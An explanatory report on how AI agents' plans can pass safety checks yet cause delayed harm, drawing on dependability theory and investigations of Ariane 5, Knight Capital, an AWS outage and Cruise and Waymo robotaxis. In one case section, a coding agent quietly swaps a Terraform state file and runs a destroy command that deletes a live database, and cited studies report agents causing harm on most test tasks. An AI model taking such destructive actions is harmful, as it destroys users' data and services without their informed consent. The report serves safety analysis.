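# Checking an agent's plan against rare and unmodelled events

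## How a plan can pass its safety check and later cause harm

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often many in a row. Before the agent acts, it or a separate checker usually predicts the results of the actions and rejects those with bad predicted results. The prediction comes from a model of the world, and every such model leaves things out. So a plan can pass a check that was done correctly and still cause harm months later, when something happens that the model did not contain. Engineers ran into the same problem in nuclear plants, oil production and large computer systems well before anyone built AI agents, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

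### The storage example

In this invented case, a company asks an agent to cut its cloud-storage bill. The agent lists everything the company pays to store and finds several hundred old snapshots (copies of a disk as it stood at one moment). No running program has read any of them for over a year. The agent confirms that newer backups exist, deletes one snapshot as a trial, runs the company's tests, deletes the rest and runs the tests again. Every test passes and the bill falls.

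Seven months later the data centre fails permanently. Engineers start the recovery procedure, which rebuilds the company's servers in another region. The fourth step starts the login server from a specific snapshot that somebody picked three years earlier. The agent deleted that snapshot, and without the login server nobody can open the newer backups.

The plan is the sequence of actions the agent intended to take, including stopping if a test failed. The world model is whatever the agent or its checker uses to predict the results of actions. It can be a formal model, a simulator or a trained network. Here it is the inventory, the access log and the tests, plus whatever the agent has learned about storage in general. The check compares the predicted result with a standard, which here is that newer backups exist and no test fails.

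After the deletions, the company's systems contain a dormant condition, a state that does no harm until a particular event, the trigger, occurs. Here the trigger is the loss of the data centre. The plan also had a latent dependency, something its safety relied on that the check did not represent. The plan was safe only if the recovery procedure could work without the old snapshots.

Some made-up numbers show how the plan could pass its check. The yearly probability of harm by this route is the probability of the trigger multiplied by the conditional harm, which is the probability that the plan leads to harm if the trigger occurs. Suppose the data centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and that recovery used to go wrong one time in 20. The company then faced a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of losing its data this way, and after the deletions it faces about 1 in 1,000. If it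 tolerates anything below 1 in 500, it would accept both risks, even though the conditional harm has risen from 5% to near certainty. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to risk for the offshore industry, treats vulnerability in much the same way, as risk conditional on an event. The company can see that the conditional harm has become much worse without a good estimate of how often data centres fail.

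### Why a good model can miss it

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a more formal account of a world model. A learned world model compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. For each possible action, it gives a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation, the reward and the safety cost. A planner applies this step repeatedly to each candidate sequence of actions and compares the imagined outcomes.

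The compression can discard information that matters for safety. According to the survey, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that matters for choosing the safe action. For example, two companies might have identical inventories, access logs and test results, while only one has a recovery procedure that uses an old snapshot. A model built from those three sources gives the same prediction for both companies, and it can predict bills and test results extremely accurately without ever telling the companies apart. Zou (2026) similarly argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operating assumptions and causal dependencies often stay outside the model, although safety claims rest on them. The post argues for an alternative and reports no experiment, but the storage example fairly illustrates the problem it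 describes.

Search increases this risk. As Wang and colleagues note, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent looking for easy savings will favour deleting items that appear to have no use, including any whose only use is missing from the model. It is therefore more likely to delete the crucial snapshot than if it deleted items at random.

A second check also helps little if it relies on the same information as the first. According to the survey, the value of a model's evaluation as evidence depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A second checker with the same inventory, log and tests would approve the deletions for the same reasons.

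### Dormant faults and latent conditions

Computer engineers have precise terms for describing this kind of delayed harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. The input that activates a dormant fault is called its activation pattern.

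In the storage example, the missing snapshot is the fault, and the recovery run supplies the activation pattern. The error is a half-built set of servers with no working login, and the failure is that the company's service does not return. Most monitoring is designed to detect errors and failures. None occurred during the seven quiet months, so the clean record was no evidence that the deletions were safe.

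Dormant faults can also be hard to activate on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when engineers cannot systematically reproduce its activation, and they say most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. Activation depends on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, or on a load high enough to upset the timing. The missing snapshot would have been easier to find, since a single rehearsal of the recovery would have exposed it.

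*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short essay by a psychologist for doctors, describes a wider class of "latent conditions". Reason also calls them "resident pathogens". They come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, which may be mistaken, "but they need not be". The conditions can lie dormant for years before they combine with local triggers and with active failures, his term for the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. According to Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, Reason's earlier book used the term "latent failures". "Conditions" suits his point better, because often nobody has failed at anything yet. His class includes understaffing and alarms that people have stopped trusting, which a computer engineer would not usually list as faults. A dormant condition can be either a fault in the engineer's sense or one of these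 wider conditions.

Reason also writes that the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee, whereas people can identify latent conditions and remedy them before anything goes wrong. He gives no figures for how often they do so, but the storage example fits his claim. Anyone who compared the list of deletions with the recovery procedure at any time in those seven months could have found the conflict, without predicting when or why the data centre would fail. But it is hard to know that the recovery procedure is the document to check when a company may have thousands.

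### Rare events, omitted events and events that resist simulation

The trigger can stand in quite different relations to the world model, and the remedy changes with the relation.

A rare event is one that the model can represent but that almost never appears in its data or test runs. Suppose the agent's simulator includes data-centre failures at a rate of one in a thousand years, and a tester runs the plan through 300 simulated years. There is about a 74% chance that no data centre fails during the test. More runs would help, and so would starting every run with a failure under way.

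The builders left out other events that they could have modelled. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discusses such gaps in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely a reactor is to have each kind of accident. An assessment may have no earthquake analysis, or may cover the plant only while it is running and ignore accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also skip fires started by an earthquake because they believe these add a negligible amount to the risk. The NRC's remedy is either to extend the model or to do a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic estimate showing that the missing piece cannot matter much. For the storage agent, extending the model would mean adding data-centre failures to the simulator, which would take an afternoon once somebody had identified the gap.

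Some events are hard to simulate even when someone has thought of them, because they depend on timing, other people's reactions or unknown configurations. The data centre might fail while another team is halfway through moving the login server. An engineer under pressure might improvise, or restart a machine whose configuration nobody wrote down. The NRC mentions the effects of ageing and organisational factors, which analysts have no agreed way to treat, and phenomena that nobody has yet recognised. A bounding analysis can only cover known items, so the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins, for unrecognised phenomena.

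Unmodelled events include omitted events, to which the world model gives no probability, and events that resist simulation, which it cannot represent. The distinction is not sharp, and combinations of events often fall under both. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association observes that a blowout was an obvious event for any risk analysis of an offshore well even before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The actual accident combined misjudged pressure tests, overlooked log data, a diverter that could not divert the gas and a cutting valve that failed to seal the well. The association doubts that anyone had considered this combination a relevant scenario beforehand. Its guide also notes that until about 1960 experts accepted that natural gas cannot explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they used too little gas to reveal the danger.

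A better-known classification sorts events by who knew about them. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three types of "black swan", or surprising extreme event: those unknown to everybody, those known to others but not to the people making the assessment, and those known but judged too improbable to happen. The missing snapshot is of the second type, since whoever wrote the recovery procedure knew that it needed one. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would reserve the term for events unknown to everybody, because they think the wider definition is counterproductive for managing risk. Their objection has some merit, since calling every hazard that an analyst overlooked or dismissed a black swan makes ordinary omissions sound like bad luck. Asking what the world model can represent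 avoids this dispute, because the answer does not depend on whether anybody was surprised.

### Five kinds of latent dependency

The things that a plan silently relies on vary a great deal, but five kinds cover much of the ground.

- A carried-over assumption held in the circumstances where people first made it and fails in new ones. "Nothing uses this snapshot" was true of normal running and false of a recovery, so the storage example belongs here.
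- A leftover function is old code or equipment that stays in place after its purpose has gone and can still act. A forgotten nightly script might delete every disk without a label, including the unlabelled disks that a recovery creates.
- A stale check was correct when the checker made it and is out of date when someone acts on it. The agent confirms on Monday that no procedure uses a snapshot, an engineer writes one on Tuesday that does, and the deletion runs on Wednesday.
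- A fallback that depends on a correct reading is safe only if the system has judged the situation rightly. Switching to the second region protects the data if the first region is down, and can corrupt it if only the link between them is down and both go on taking orders.
- A shared resource is something that several safeguards need although people count them as independent. Two backups in different cities give little protection if both need the same login server.

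A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several safeguards together. Avižienis and colleagues list this among the reasons why fault-tolerant systems disappoint, because the designers assumed failures would be independent when they were in fact related. They also warn that old components kept in a new system because its users need them may have incomplete or wrong specifications. The Norwegian guide gives the example of an analysis that assumes workers will follow a particular procedure, which is never certain in practice.

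These kinds of failure overlap. In the storage example, the company carried over an assumption, but it lost its data because every newer backup shared a login server. An investigator could reasonably treat either as the main cause.

### Harm without intent

The harm described so far can happen even if neither the agent nor the user intends it. The storage agent's action fits what Avižienis and colleagues call a deliberate but non-malicious fault. Someone takes the action deliberately, often to save money or preserve performance, and recognises it as a fault only after the system has failed.

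*JANUS* (2026) attributes the risk in AI agents' long tasks to delayed consequences rather than harmful intent. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a database's structure, an action that looks harmless but causes harm one or two steps later. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate software through its screens, on tasks where the agent had to combine information from the screens to recognise the harm. Open-weight and flagship configurations caused the harm on 70.9 to 91.6% of these tasks without extended reasoning, and on 17.5 to 51.9% with it. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate for general models fell to 1.1 to 22.0%. Proprietary models caused the harm far less often, but also did less of the harmless work.

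So these agents mostly had the relevant knowledge but did not combine it. The storage agent is in a worse position because the decisive fact is in a document it never opened. Somebody would have to find that fact before anyone could write the warning sentence.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Accident investigations show in more detail than any other source how a dormant condition was triggered and caused actual harm. They cannot show how often such conditions lead to harm, because nobody investigates the many plans that left similar conditions that were never triggered.

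A certified bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm that someone has proved or estimated relative to a world model. Theory can establish what follows from such a bound. Proofs about plans go further and cover every course of events the model allows, but they don't show whether the model's assumptions hold in the real world. Operating records include events that no modeller thought of, though rare events appear in them only a few times or never. Testers can simulate a rare event as often as they like, but only if someone knew how to include it in the simulation.

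Researchers can experiment on language-model agents by varying one thing at a time. They can test a guard, a separate program that judges a proposed action before the agent carries it out. They can also use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. Because the researchers choose which failures to inject, the results cover only failures they thought of.

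Hazard analysis works backwards from the harm. An analyst of the storage plan would start with "the company cannot restore its data" and ask what would have to be true for that to happen. The analyst would get to the recovery procedure fairly quickly, without estimating how often data centres fail. The analysis produces a list of conditions to look for, without probabilities, and its quality depends on how well the analyst knows the company's systems.

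## Investigations of software failures set off by rare conditions

Three official reports describe software failures at a rocket launch, a stockbroker and a cloud-computing company in enough detail to follow each step from a passed check to the harm. None of the failures involved an AI agent. In a fourth case, from February 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a live database, and the man who ran it published his own account soon afterwards.

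### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a calculation the rocket did not need.

Ariane 5 steered by an inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket points and how it moves. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the main computer detected a failure in the first. The units' design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

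The software included an alignment routine, which finds the vertical and north while the rocket stands on the pad. Its results are useless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If the countdown was halted in its last few seconds, the routine let controllers restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that people saw no reason to change software that worked.

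The routine calculated the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the number became too large and the conversion failed in the backup unit. The specification required a unit with any such error to report it, store a record and shut down its processor, so the backup shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket disintegrated at 39 seconds, before the alignment routine was due to switch itself off at 47 seconds.

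The engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80%, and they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4's flight path, and the assumption was carried over to Ariane 5. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in the analysis, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

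The later tests had the same gap, since none of them ran the real inertial unit through Ariane 5's flight. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the specification did not contain them. Other engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, including degraded trajectories and equipment failures, but replaced both inertial units with software stand-ins. The project had originally planned to include the real units but decided against this in 1992, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified.

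According to the Board, a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure. Investigators later ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events, which supports the Board's claim.

The backup added practically no protection because it was designed for random hardware failures, which the Board found engineers had concentrated on across the programme. Shutting down a unit and switching to a spare makes sense when a part breaks at random. This was a common-cause failure, in which both units failed in the same way because they ran the same program on the same input. The Board pointed out that both units were still in working order when they switched themselves off.

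Ariane 5's planned flight path triggered the failure. No Ariane 4 had flown that path, but the first Ariane 5 launch was certain to follow it.

### Knight Capital

The event that triggered the failure at Knight Capital was also scheduled in advance. Knight was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight changed its order-routing software to take part. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's announcement (2013), and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

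Knight's router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If called after that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely. For the 2012 update, Knight reused the flag (a yes/no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. It meant to delete the old code at the same time, so that the flag would start the new function instead.

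Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router on that server received 212 parent orders and sent out millions of child orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight lost more than $460 million.

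The staff made things worse during those 45 minutes by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers as well. Reverting to the previous version is a standard response to a bad update, but this fallback depends on diagnosing the problem correctly, and here the problem was in the previous version.

Knight had checked its controls the year before, to comply with a new SEC rule. The compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed with other staff that they worked as intended. Most of the controls against erroneous orders acted before an order reached the router, and the 212 incoming orders were valid. The review did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and later reviews did not consider unused code on the servers.

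The SEC lists several simple checks that could have prevented the loss. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. The SEC also criticises Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This control seems the most useful for unmodelled events, because it would have worked even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed. However, it could have stopped the router only after the first bad orders, and only if Knight had designed it to do so.

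### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the trigger really was rare. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names on the internet into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the company automates this. A program called the Planner writes "DNS plans", which are lists of the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently put these lists into effect. Call two of the copies A and B. The failure went as follows:

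1. A checked that its DNS plan was newer than the one in force, which it was, and started updating the service's various addresses.
2. A ran into unusually long delays, while the Planner produced many newer DNS plans.
3. B applied one of the newest to every address and started its clean-up, which deletes DNS plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new DNS plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
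5. B's clean-up deleted A's old DNS plan, which was now in force, and the main address stopped leading anywhere.

This happened at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers restored the DNS information at 2:25 am, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, over fourteen hours after it started.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the delay in a talk (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one had failed to get it several times in a row. The team had considered that an Enactor might apply a slightly old DNS plan, which would do no harm because a newer one would soon replace it. They had not considered a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. The stale check was therefore safe only while delays stayed short, and the clean-up was safe only while nobody put a very old DNS plan back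 into service.

The next update would normally have repaired the damage soon afterwards. But each update also saved a pointer to the previous DNS plan, so that operators could return to it quickly. That plan no longer existed and the code could not handle a missing one, so every further update failed and the damage had to be repaired manually.

Other safeguards failed later that day. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as designed, and had a bypass in case the system holding account data failed to respond. That system instead returned invalid data, so the bypass did not start and customers could not open support cases. The system that manages physical servers had lost its claims on many of them while DynamoDB was unreachable. It then tried to renew so many at once that the renewals expired before it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.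 *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) therefore treats the DNS defect as only the trigger and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the defect. Howard said that engineers could run a unit test, which exercises one small piece of code, a million times without seeing this sequence. A model checker is better suited because it explores every possible order of steps in a simplified system, however improbable. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a model with one Planner and two Enactors and gave it the rule that the DNS must stay valid even if an older DNS plan replaces a newer one. The checker stored 23,201 states and found a violation. In its counterexample, the faster Enactor applies plan 4, deletes plans 1 and 2 and pauses. The slower one applies plan 3, and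 the faster one then resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Younas removed the fault by making the problematic steps indivisible, so that neither Enactor could interrupt the other during them.

Younas had to guess at parts of AWS's design, so the model shows that this type of check can find the fault, but not that it would have found it in the real code. AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage and built one afterwards. According to Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that discussed the talk, AWS then discovered that the original design did not have the fault and that later changes had introduced it. A model made at design time would therefore have correctly passed the check, and AWS would have needed to update the model and run it again whenever the system changed.

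### A coding agent deletes a live database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how, on 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He managed both projects with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". The agent had advised him to keep the projects separate, but he shared one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

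Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing, and the agent began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to identify and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one.

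The agent then proposed to run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes the resources listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's servers, network and database, along with two and a half years of students' work.

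Grigorev had counted on the automated snapshots as a separate safeguard, but AWS deleted them along with the database, so one command removed both the database and its backups. AWS support eventually found a copy that he could not see in his own account and restored it after about 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

The agent's argument would have been sound if the state file had still listed only the duplicates. Anyone who read the file immediately before the deletion would have seen the live database there. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. An automatic test also restores the latest backup every night and checks that the database can be read. This is sensible and leaves a spare copy, but the test alone would not have revealed that the snapshots depended on the database, because they were presumably fine every night until the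 deletion. To discover that, he would have had to delete a disposable database with the same settings and see whether its snapshots survived.

This is one operator's account of one evening, and a tired engineer without an agent could have made the same mistake. But the account shows that an agent can destroy production data through a routine clean-up that both the agent and its user consider safe.

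### What case reports cannot show

People choose these cases because something went badly wrong. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. It would not have published one if the same timing fault had deleted a DNS plan that nobody was using. The reports do mention some conditions that did no harm for a long time. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for seven years after the change that broke it, and Ariane 4 flew safely with the same unprotected conversion.

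Successful checks are even harder to see. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that design reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", but someone who knew only about flight 501 might conclude that they are worthless.

For the same reason, case reports can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The SEC's account of Knight would be the same whether one in ten firms with a function like Power Peg eventually suffered a loss like Knight's or one in 100,000 did. The reports also can't establish how much harm to expect when the trigger occurs, because they leave out the times it occurred and somebody caught the problem in time.

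Hindsight can also make warnings seem more obvious than they were at the time. On the morning of Knight's loss, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. The SEC calls them a potential opportunity to fix the problem, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. At AWS, one alarm pointed directly to the cause of the outage, but Howard's team needed 15 minutes to find it among hundreds of others, even though they already knew something was wrong.

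The tests that would have exposed these failures are also easier to choose afterwards. Younas acknowledges this about the AWS model. He took one of its rules, that nobody may delete the active DNS plan, from AWS's description of what went wrong. The Ariane engineers had four reasons for leaving the inertial units out of their simulations, including the poor precision of the available test signals, and the Board accepted all four as technically valid. Showing that a test would have exposed a failure does not show that a team with a limited budget should have chosen it over the many others it could have run.

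Investigations can also draw too specific a lesson. Howard said he learns little from reviews whose only actions are to fix the bug and add a test for it, because the next bug will be different. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after the market reopened. Knight then added a check for test data and restricted that one system. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems, and the router failed ten months later.

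## Investigations of driverless-car failures

A driverless car repeatedly predicts what the people and vehicles around it will do, compares possible paths and drives along one of them. Its designers know it will meet situations it cannot handle, so they give it fallbacks. It can stop, pull over, or ask a person at a remote centre for help. In San Francisco, one of these fallbacks worsened a pedestrian's injuries in 2023, and another helped block the streets during a power cut in 2025.

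### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian started crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

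Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the crash, together with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both. The lawyers mostly examined what the company had told regulators, and Exponent examined what the car did.

After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but after a frontal collision with a person the car should stop and stay there.

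Exponent traced the wrong choice to the way the software located the impact, which was from the object's last tracked position before the collision. The tracking relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the pedestrian was by then so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and triggered the pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have counted as having pulled over, but someone had mislabelled the edge of that lane in its map, so it drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

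The software had also stopped reliably classifying her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the pull-over, because it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person when choosing its response. Cruise's engineers had not given it an equally cautious default for mistakes about where the car had hit her.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that engineers also need to look for "functional insufficiencies", situations in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. He also criticises the term "minimal risk condition", which the industry uses for the state a car reaches by stopping or pulling over. The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other options may be safer.

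Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the car was pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without the staff's permission, because it had just lost track of a person whom another vehicle had hit. The staff might have stopped the manoeuvre if the car had waited for them.

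The other safeguard did limit the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel began to turn differently from the rest. The software detected this mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car three seconds later. It still had not recognised that anybody was underneath, although her legs were in view of a side camera throughout. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check worked without a correct diagnosis of the problem, as would the comparison of incoming and outgoing orders that the SEC wanted at Knight Capital.

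Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman points to Exponent's calculation that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the collision. They agree about the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

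Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. It also spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the lack of earlier pedestrian injuries was weak evidence about this fault.

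Some Cruise staff regarded the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was improbable, but according to the recall report, the fault could appear after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, including somebody who had tripped. A tester could have started from "there is a person under the car" without thinking of the Nissan.

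California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgement and leadership but no evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. The company later ceased operations.

### The Waymo blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. This figure comes from Waymo (2026), the company's answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services.

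Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Three days later, Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So the cars could usually get through these junctions, and the wait for confirmation was a large part of the problem.

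An invented example shows how such a queue builds up. Suppose that remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and that 30 a minute arrive on an ordinary day, so hardly any car waits. In a blackout, 100 arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 50 a minute and reaches 1,500 after half an hour. A car that asks for help at that point waits 30 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall to 30 a minute, the staff still need 75 minutes to clear the backlog.

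These numbers are illustrative and fit a larger fleet than the one in San Francisco that night. A waiting car does not reach new junctions, so it makes no new requests. In a fixed fleet, the queue would stop growing once about half the cars were waiting, because the rest would send only 50 requests a minute. That would still leave many cars stationary and blocking other traffic.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo explained what happened, Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could cause even longer delays than a shortage of staff. Waymo later confirmed the backlog but did not describe how it sorted the queue.

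Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) repeats a newspaper's figure of 1,600 stalled vehicles. That figure is almost certainly this count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

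The effects on emergency services were more serious than one would expect from the count. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire.

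The city had a separate Waymo telephone line for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on this line. This was a common-cause failure, because the blackout both stranded the cars and slowed the line the city needed to get them moved.

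### Waymo's explanation and changes

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. It is now adapting them to its current scale. The company had kept its early assumption that somebody would usually be free to answer, which held while the fleet was small and the cars got into difficulty at different times. A blackout puts many cars in difficulty at once, and a larger fleet then sends more requests even if each car behaves as before.

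By the end of January 2026 Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so they make fewer requests. In the invented example, the backlog would stop growing if the cars made half as many requests, so the second change could plausibly prevent a repeat of what happened during the blackout.

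It also removes some human checks. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have resolved the jams if the company had let them proceed without those checks. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how often the staff would have told a car to wait. Asking for help is still a sound policy in many situations, and the next section sets out the conditions.

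### Critics and regulators

Koopman also said, according to the Cyprus Mail, that a company which handles a blackout badly should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake, and that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not ask for this. Missy Cummings, director of a robotics centre at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that remote staff are there for when a car does not respond as it should. She wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both think that operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This seems sensible because this kind of failure may not appear at all in a small fleet.

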